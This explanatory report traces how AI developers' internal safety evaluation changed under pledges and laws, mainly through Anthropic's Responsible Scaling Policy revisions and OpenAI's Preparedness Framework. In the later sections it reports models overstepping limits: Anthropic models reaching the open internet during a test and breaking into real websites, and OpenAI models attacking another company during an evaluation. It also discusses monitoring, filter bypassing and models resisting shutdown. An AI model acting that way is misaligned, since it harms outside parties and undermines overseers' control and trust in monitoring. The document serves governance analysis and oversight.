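# How internal safety evaluation at AI developers changes under outside requirements

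## What internal safety evaluation is and who can require it

Internal safety evaluation is the testing and review an AI developer does on its own models to judge whether they are safe to train further, use or release. The developer chooses which dangers to test for, runs the tests, assesses the results and usually makes the final decision. Many large developers describe this process in a safety framework, a policy that names the severe risks the company tests for, the results that trigger safeguards and the people who decide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an AI safety research non-profit, lists twelve companies that had such a policy in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

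Internal safety evaluation began as a voluntary practice. Governments started asking for it in 2023, then wrote parts of it into law, and in 2026 began requiring outsiders to check it.

### How a developer reviews a model

Suppose a company has nearly finished training a language model more capable than anything it has sold. Its safety staff start from a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI model to severe harm. In this case, someone with a science degree and little laboratory experience wants to make a known pathogen, and the AI model supplies the steps they could not work out alone. METR found that help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are among the most common threats in company frameworks.

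The staff then test the model's capabilities. They ask it biology questions, compare its answers with those of experts, and give novices access to it to see how much further they get. For these tests they use a variant that seldom refuses, rather than relying on the version customers will see. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score low on a test of dangerous knowledge, but a user who later gets around the refusals can still obtain that knowledge. The testers also give the variant software tools and carefully written prompts. These steps are called elicitation, and METR warns that without them, tests may badly underestimate what a model can do. Because full testing takes a lot of work, some companies reserve it for models flagged by a quicker screen. Microsoft, for example, runs a short check during and after training, and does the deeper assessment only on models with frontier-level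 abilities.

The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or further review. A few companies use numerical thresholds. xAI's framework, in the version that METR quotes, permits release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. More often, the threshold is described in words. Microsoft rates a model as high-risk if it gives a "meaningful uplift" to a person with some scientific training who is trying to make a known weapon. Deciding how much help is meaningful requires judgement, and the tests may not settle the question. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help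 someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose the imaginary model reaches the same point. The staff train it to refuse such requests, add a separate program that scans questions and answers for dangerous biology, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. They also tighten security around the weights, the numbers that would let a thief run the model. Then they test their safeguards by attacking them, and some attacks will probably get through. Bengio and colleagues note that, by developers' own figures, attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, a common technique that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The staff therefore pass an estimate of the remaining risk to the next stage.

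A review group, typically of senior staff, reads the results and recommends releasing the model, releasing it with more safeguards, or waiting. Executives then decide. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. In our example, the executives approve the release with the biology filter on, and the company publishes a model report, which gives the evaluation results and the reasons for releasing the model. Developers often call the published version a system card. The developer should test the model again after a large update.

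A company's engineers may use a model for weeks before its release, to write code or run experiments. A review that covers only the public launch will miss this internal use.

### Scope, authority and independence

The missed weeks of internal use are a gap in scope, which is the set of models, risks, and stages of development and use that a review covers. Frameworks differ a good deal in scope. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's list of risks included harmful manipulation and models that escape their developers' control, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

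A review's authority can range from giving advice to blocking a release. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained a commitment to halt deployment under some conditions, and eight contained a commitment to halt development. The effect of these commitments depends on who decides whether the conditions have been met, which is often the same executive who wants to release the product.

Reviewers are independent to the extent that they don't report to the people whose work they judge, or depend on them for pay or career advancement. A safety researcher whose promotion depends on the head of product has little independence, however honest the researcher is. An outside evaluator has more, though perhaps less than it seems if they need the company's permission to access the model and hope for another contract.

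The cases that follow differ on all three counts, as well as in what triggered each change and the penalty for not meeting the requirement.

### Kinds of outside requirement

The weakest outside requirement is a public pledge, in which a company promises a government that it will test its models. A company that breaks the promise mainly risks its reputation.

A disclosure law requires the company to publish its framework and report its results. California's law, SB 53, goes a little further by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, so the state enforces rules that the company wrote. A code of practice gives detail to a broad legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models, in very general terms, to evaluate them and reduce their risks, and the EU's code sets out measures for doing so. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company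 that signs agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, which means the code also applies to release decisions.

Legislators have hesitated to require audits by outside evaluators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how drafts in both California and New York included this requirement before it was removed. Both states now ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, while Illinois kept the requirement in 2026.

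A court order binds one company, usually after regulators have accused it of breaking the law. It can prescribe the review in detail, and disobeying it is itself an offence. Facebook's privacy review has run under such an order.

The strongest power is the power to block, which lets a government keep a product off the market. It is common in aviation but rare in AI. California's legislature came close to granting it in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills. The federal government used a related power on June 12, 2026, when it issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

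Stronger outside enforcement does not always give safety evaluations more authority inside the company. A voluntary pledge can commit a developer never to release a dangerous model, while a disclosure law backed by fines may leave the release decision entirely to the chief executive.

Most of these rules leave much of the review's content to the developer. They are examples of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to plan and run its own risk controls rather than meet a set technical standard. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studied this approach in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and contrasted it with two more traditional ones. A technology-based rule prescribes the equipment, such as a certain filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule sets the result, such as a limit on smoke, and lets the firm choose how to achieve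 it. Both are hard to write for AI because there is no agreed measurement that shows a model is safe. But under management-based regulation, the regulator must judge whether the firm manages itself well, and the paper found considerable ambiguity about what "good management" is.

### From ethics boards to required review

Before 2023, some technology companies sought outside scrutiny through ethics boards they set up themselves. On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside experts to consider hard questions such as facial recognition. Writing for the company, Walker (2019) explained in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council was to meet four times that year. The choice of members, who included the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, drew an almost immediate outcry, according to Axios' *Google ends controversial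 AI advisory board* (2019). Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it.

The AI ethics board at Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, lasted for years and had some influence. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members credited it with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products. In spring 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, Axon announced a far larger plan to station such drones in schools and public places, without the consultation it had promised. Nine members resigned, and Axon halted the project at about the same time, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The board was fairly independent, but its vote was only advisory, and the strongest step its members could take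 was to resign publicly.

Governments became involved in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised at the White House to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on what the systems could and could not do, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, pointed out that the promises about particular systems applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which left out everything already on sale.

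The next round of commitments came closer to setting out a procedure. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to assign responsibility for the work inside the company, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. In the extreme case, they agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others, and only had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in the assessment. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty signatories still had not published a framework in December 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua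 Bengio welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

Company policies and laws developed during the same period as the pledges. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it repeatedly. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year and added a legal framework alongside it in 2026. The EU completed its code of practice in 2025, which affected Google DeepMind's framework, among others. California and New York enacted their laws the same year, and Illinois followed in 2026. The White House accord of September 2026 added promises of internal safety teams and outside auditors. China requires AI companies to have ethics committees.

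Several older systems show how such reviews can change over a longer time. Facebook, now Meta, built up internal review of privacy and research. American universities must submit covered research on human subjects to an institutional review board, a committee that can reject it. In aviation and banking, regulators rely on checks done by some company employees.

### Paperwork or show

Some critics fear that required review will turn into paperwork and slow good work down. Reviewers must answer for approving something harmful, but hardly anyone notices when a slow review delays a useful project, so new checks follow each failure and few are ever removed. At an AI company, the people filling in the forms may be the ones who would otherwise be testing models. The Trump administration has made a version of this argument its policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as CSIS recounts, opens with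 a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and the administration wants one light federal law to replace the state laws. The worry extends beyond opponents of regulation. Experts told CSIS that SB 1047 would have seemed too burdensome even to staunch European supporters of AI safety.

Other critics fear that internal evaluation is for show and has no real power. The company chooses the tests, pays the testers and can overrule them, and Bengio is among the researchers who object that companies should not "grade their own homework". Some evidence supports them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on the security of model weights. They also cite an analysis of twenty organisations by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which found that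 few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. CSIS quotes a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Such an index depends heavily on what companies publish, so a firm that tested well but published little would score badly.

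A legal duty may not solve the problem either. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, supported wider use of these strategies but cautioned that they will not always change firms' performance much.

Both fears can come true in the same company, since a long report that never changes a decision wastes the staff's time and protects nobody. Cases in which a review changed what the company did would be better evidence, and a few exist. The three developers that strengthened their safeguards in 2025 acted on their own test results, and Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues could not yet tell whether the government frameworks would produce more such cases, because most of those frameworks were less than a year old.

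## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote the policy before any law required one and still describes it as voluntary. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The largest revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready and began publishing regular reports on the risks from its models.

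| Version | Scope | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests every three months | No training or release without adequate safeguards | An internal officer oversees the policy |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds automated AI research; tests every six months | Keeps the commitment, loosens the testing rules | Adds internal critique and outside expert input |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds help to state weapons programs | Ends the duty to prepare the next level's tests early | No change |
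| 2.2, May 2025 | Leaves sophisticated insiders out of the security standard | No change | No change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Adds regular risk reports, including on some internal models | Ends the general commitment to pause | Requires outside review under narrow conditions |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold | Confirms that the company may still choose to pause | No change |
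| 3.2, April 2026 | No change | No change | Lets a trust request outside review and approve reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons | No change | No change |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold again | No change | Fewer staff see the full risk report |

### A promise to pause

The 2023 version tied each capability threshold to a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank. Anthropic (2026) recalled when it announced version 3.0 that it had been hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

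Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, even if competitors went ahead. A worrying test result could therefore, in principle, halt both a product launch and the training of the next model. Few internal reviews have that much formal authority. But Anthropic also designed the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy.

The testing rules required staff to repeat their evaluations every three months, spend a set share of computing power on elicitation, and show a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and models with a dangerous capability.

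The promise did affect what the company built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its engineers developed classifiers that filter out content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and says the policy sped up the work. That is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist, and some competitors have since built similar ones.

### Late tests and looser rules

After the policy's first year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed it. The results, on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), include four lapses. The latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had replaced the tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. In one domain, they had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques,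 such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The missing elicitation techniques were probably the most serious, and the three-day delay was minor by comparison. But Anthropic was reviewing itself, so the list includes only the lapses it found and chose to publish.

Anthropic addressed three of the lapses by changing the rules. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six, cleared up the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that the three-month deadline had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It promised to change its practice only on elicitation, by keeping track of the gaps.

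Version 2.0 also replaced tests specified in advance with a new requirement. For each model, staff had to argue that it was still far from any dangerous threshold. This let them use better tests as they found them, but it made a breach harder to identify, because outsiders can check a score more easily than an argument. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It also turned the threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. For internal use, Anthropic required access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive attack testing needed for a public release.

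Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic released version 2.1, which added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also withdrew the company's promise to define the tests for each safety level before models reached the level below. Anthropic activated ASL-3 two months later, when the old promise would have required ASL-4 tests to be ready. Version 2.2, also released in May, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The company reasoned that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's refusals than from a few employees stealing its weights. Withdrawing the promise and excluding these insiders may both have been sensible, but each change eased a requirement shortly before or just as it began to apply.

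### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By early 2026, Anthropic had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. The threshold for automated AI research was similarly hard to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like.

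Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels by itself. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by then, but US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of its scaling policy.

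Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

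Version 3.0 therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two can differ widely. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal its models and even its own chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that point is to pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its attack testing and publish reports. The company expects to lead the industry in these practices but does not guarantee that they will make the models safe.

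An appendix on competitors still contains some commitments to delay. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. Both commitments depend on information about other companies that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

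### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic must produce a risk report every three to six months. Unlike a model report, it covers the company's models together and gives an overall judgement, including whether the benefits of going ahead justify the remaining risks. It covers all public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, including, at a minimum, models doing large-scale research without human direction. The company must also review decisions it made between reports to use such models internally. This extends the review to the weeks or months before a release, and to models that Anthropic never releases.

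Anthropic had already tried the format. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might take harmful actions on their own and rated the risk as very low. Anthropic published it with critiques by an internal team and by METR. The company has since produced reports on single models, including one on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

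Internal experts draft each risk report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects most of the board. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic adds little to dangers that other developers already create.

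Anthropic must obtain outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a safety researcher could not properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Review would not be compulsory for a highly dangerous model if Anthropic published nearly everything about it, or for a heavily redacted report on a model just short of the threshold.

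The rules for choosing reviewers are stricter. Neither a reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial stake in Anthropic, and those individuals may not have a family member, partner or housemate at the company. The organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers receive a nearly complete text of the report and may publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. It normally sends them the report after its executives have approved it, around the time the board receives it, so the review informs the public and later decisions more than the current one. The company hopes to reverse this order eventually.

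METR's work on the first risk report, from February 2026, illustrates what a reviewer can learn. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that Anthropic's conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A reader who knew only that the company had "determined" its model to be below the threshold might have assumed the evidence was stronger.

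### Public goals in place of hard requirements

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report publicly on whether it meets them and to avoid making them easier just because it has fallen short. The company hopes this will keep some of the pressure that earlier versions of the policy put on staff, without forcing a halt.

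Anthropic has met several of its goals so far. By April 2, 2026, it had launched its planned security projects and finished an internal report on how data retention rules could improve its safeguards. A harder goal was to develop an internal method of bypassing its own biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, a program that pays people to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties the company had run between April and September. The comparison makes the result more credible than an announcement alone would, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded it.

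### The Trust's new power and the moving thresholds

Version 3.2 (April 29, 2026) made the most important change to the independence of reviews since the rewrite. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, even when the two conditions for a compulsory review do not hold. It also required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly and gave the Trust the right to approve the reviewers, so the company can no longer choose a friendly reviewer alone. The Trust's new power covers only the review, however, and a critical reviewer still cannot block a release.

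Over the same months, Anthropic twice changed the AI research threshold on which compulsory review depends. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling progress itself. Version 3.1 settled on progress, which might require much more than doubling productivity. Suppose that in a normal year developers train with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make that power three times as effective. Effective computing power then grows ninefold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. To cross the threshold, a model would have to help bring about the 81-fold increase in one year.

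Version 3.4 also ruled out counting the threshold as crossed when AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing down. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. A second way to cross the threshold is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Even so, both clarifications made the first way harder to satisfy and a compulsory outside review less likely.

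In version 3.0, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons applied to models that could significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit.

Employees can also report breaches. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its internal policy for doing so, adding more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Staff may report anonymously, and can go to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a board member if the complaint concerns that officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, and the company promises to protect the people who make them. Version 3.4 also changed how much information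 employees get, which affects their ability to spot problems. Anthropic now has to share the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance, as before. The others see a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some passages as reasons for the change.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the period to July 15. Its section on policy changes lists the two redefined thresholds, the new coverage dates, the rules on redaction, and changes to governance and review. A later section describes a review that takes place before the company uses a new model internally.

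*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes that review as much shorter than one before a public release and consisting mostly of discussions among the main people involved. Much of the evidence comes from earlier snapshots of the model, because the finished one is too new. For an unreleased system called Model 2, Anthropic first allowed limited use in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but objects that internal use may pose the greatest danger, in which case the main review should come before it.

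Model 2 also shows how much the requirement for outside review depends on the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's best public model, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. On a test built from research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. It therefore judged Model 2 to be below the threshold, so no outside review was required. The Trust could have requested one but had not, and Mowshowitz urged it to do so next time.

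Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of serious harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz describes one in which a test gave Anthropic's models unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they broke into real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it later searched its records, after similar trouble at OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks this weakens the report's argument that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a model misbehaving.

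Another failure involved the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic had announced as active in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) drew attention to the report's disclosure that the classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Throughout that period, Anthropic's review process missed or failed to correct the exception, which covered 133 million chats. The disclosure still counts in favour of risk reports, since a report limited to a new model's test scores might never have included it.

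### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, a co-author of the 2025 pilot report, argued for the February rewrite. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. The argument for this view is that rigid requirements distort safety work, because staff work to satisfy the wording of a rule when they could be reducing a danger. The three-month testing deadline is a good example. Anthropic also came to see fixed lists of future safeguards as too rigid, since nobody knows which ones a future model will need.

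But a company can correct a bad deadline without giving up its promise to pause. Mowshowitz accepts that rules should sometimes become more lenient, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a decision is pending. He thinks a commitment matters most when the company has come to believe it shouldn't apply. He expects developers to redefine a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act with caution if a model seems dangerous but hasn't crossed one.

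Mowshowitz's more serious charge is that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, making it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He credits the company with announcing the change in advance. In a follow-up post, he concluded that version 3.0 is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

Anthropic answers that it always described the policy as a living document, and that it changed course openly before reaching the levels it could not meet. In version 3.1 it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. These points do not fully answer the criticism. Someone who joined or supported the company because of the 2023 promise could reasonably have expected revisions to the tests, but the pause was the policy's main promise. Freedom to pause is also much weaker than an obligation to pause, because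 every developer already has that freedom.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reached a more mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It saw value in the risk reports, which let Anthropic tell the public that the industry is taking unacceptable risks even if the company decides to proceed. It also pointed out that outside review becomes compulsory only when a model meets a very high threshold. The Trust's new power, which came two months after version 3.0, partly answers that criticism, and would answer it more convincingly if the Trust used it. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of the risk reports, but after reading the August report he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

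### Law, competition and experience

Most of the changes up to 2025 came from experience. Anthropic rewrote its rules after deadlines proved too short and fixed tests went out of date. Experience also explains part of version 3.0, because Anthropic had learned by then that it could not clearly tell whether models had crossed its thresholds. The incidents of 2026 affected the risk rating more directly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it again attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after those incidents were disclosed.

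However, uncertainty about thresholds would not have required Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. It could have paused whenever it was unsure. In 2025 it did act cautiously, activating ASL-3 without proof that its model was dangerous, but it could take that precaution without pausing. In 2026 it faced the prospect of safeguards so demanding that it might have to pause while competitors continued, so competition was probably the main reason it dropped the commitment. The evidence for this is mainly Anthropic's own explanation, in which it describes the problem as one of public safety. A business that expected to lose customers during a pause would have had the same reason to change the policy.

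The law had little direct effect on the text of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and similar laws. That framework uses the laws' definitions of catastrophic risk, which include specific thresholds. The Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term more loosely, to mean roughly a threat to human existence or to the stability of the world. The policy concentrates on the measures that Anthropic considers most important and leaves any further legal requirements to separate documents. Since California enforces the framework that a company publishes to comply with the law, this separation appears to let Anthropic revise its voluntary promises without changing its legal ones.

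The policy influenced the law more than the law influenced the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the EU later required developers to have such frameworks. Anthropic had hoped for this from the beginning. It had also hoped governments would coordinate the more demanding safeguards before its models needed them. When they did not, Anthropic moved those safeguards into its recommendations for the industry.

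## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its 2026 legal framework

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. It published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when no law required one, and rewrote it in April 2025. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic had already separated its voluntary and legal promises in much the same way, but OpenAI's frameworks have been tested more severely. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the first, and less than two months after OpenAI published the second, its models attacked another company during a safety evaluation.

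### Who reviews and who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff prepare up to two reports on a model before its release. They start with automated tests. Each test has a threshold score, set in advance, and a model that reaches it may have a dangerous level of ability. The results go into a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a dangerous level, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which explains how the model could cause severe harm, how well the planned protections work and how much risk remains.

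Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under the framework's first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a dedicated team did the technical work and reported to this group. The group can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations. It then recommends releasing the model, changing the conditions of release or strengthening the safeguards. It must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

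The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group, so the group cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice. Executives appoint its members for one-year terms and choose the chair, who makes final decisions within the group. If a member kept opposing launches, the executives who wanted them could replace that member within a year.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and can review decisions, which the board can reverse. On paper, then, only the board can stop a release that the chief executive wants, but the framework does not require executives to wait for the committee before going ahead.

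A binding agreement with California now requires one part of this structure. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who was among the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, signed the agreement with the company. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agreement requires an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. OpenAI cannot remove this requirement on its own, as it could if the committee existed only under a voluntary framework.

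### What changed in April 2025

The 2025 version of the framework replaced four risk levels with two. A model that could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon is "High", and one that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one is "Critical". High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what the safeguards for Critical models should be, so it committed to halting development until it had. Anthropic made a similar commitment to pause in 2023 and later withdrew it.

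OpenAI may, however, lower its own requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

The new version extended the review to important agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), even if OpenAI uses them only internally. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

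OpenAI shortened its list of risks and now sets thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", as did models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI studies these categories without setting thresholds for them.

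OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion mostly needs a response from society, and said it would handle its own part through investigations of misuse and product rules against political manipulation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a wider response "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI's argument works reasonably well for ordinary propaganda but is much weaker for such a model, which could plausibly cause harm on the scale the framework covers.

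### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released it without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the framework requires at that level. California's SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding, had taken effect in January, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

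OpenAI denied violating the law. It said the extra protections apply only when a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). According to the company's tests and its Safety Advisory Group, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

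The Midas Project has a good case based on the framework's text. OpenAI mentions autonomy when describing the danger of a High cyber model, but its list of required safeguards calls for protection against misalignment without making autonomy a condition. However, the list limits this requirement to "large-scale internal deployment", so whether OpenAI broke it depends partly on how widely its staff were using the model, which outsiders had little way of knowing.

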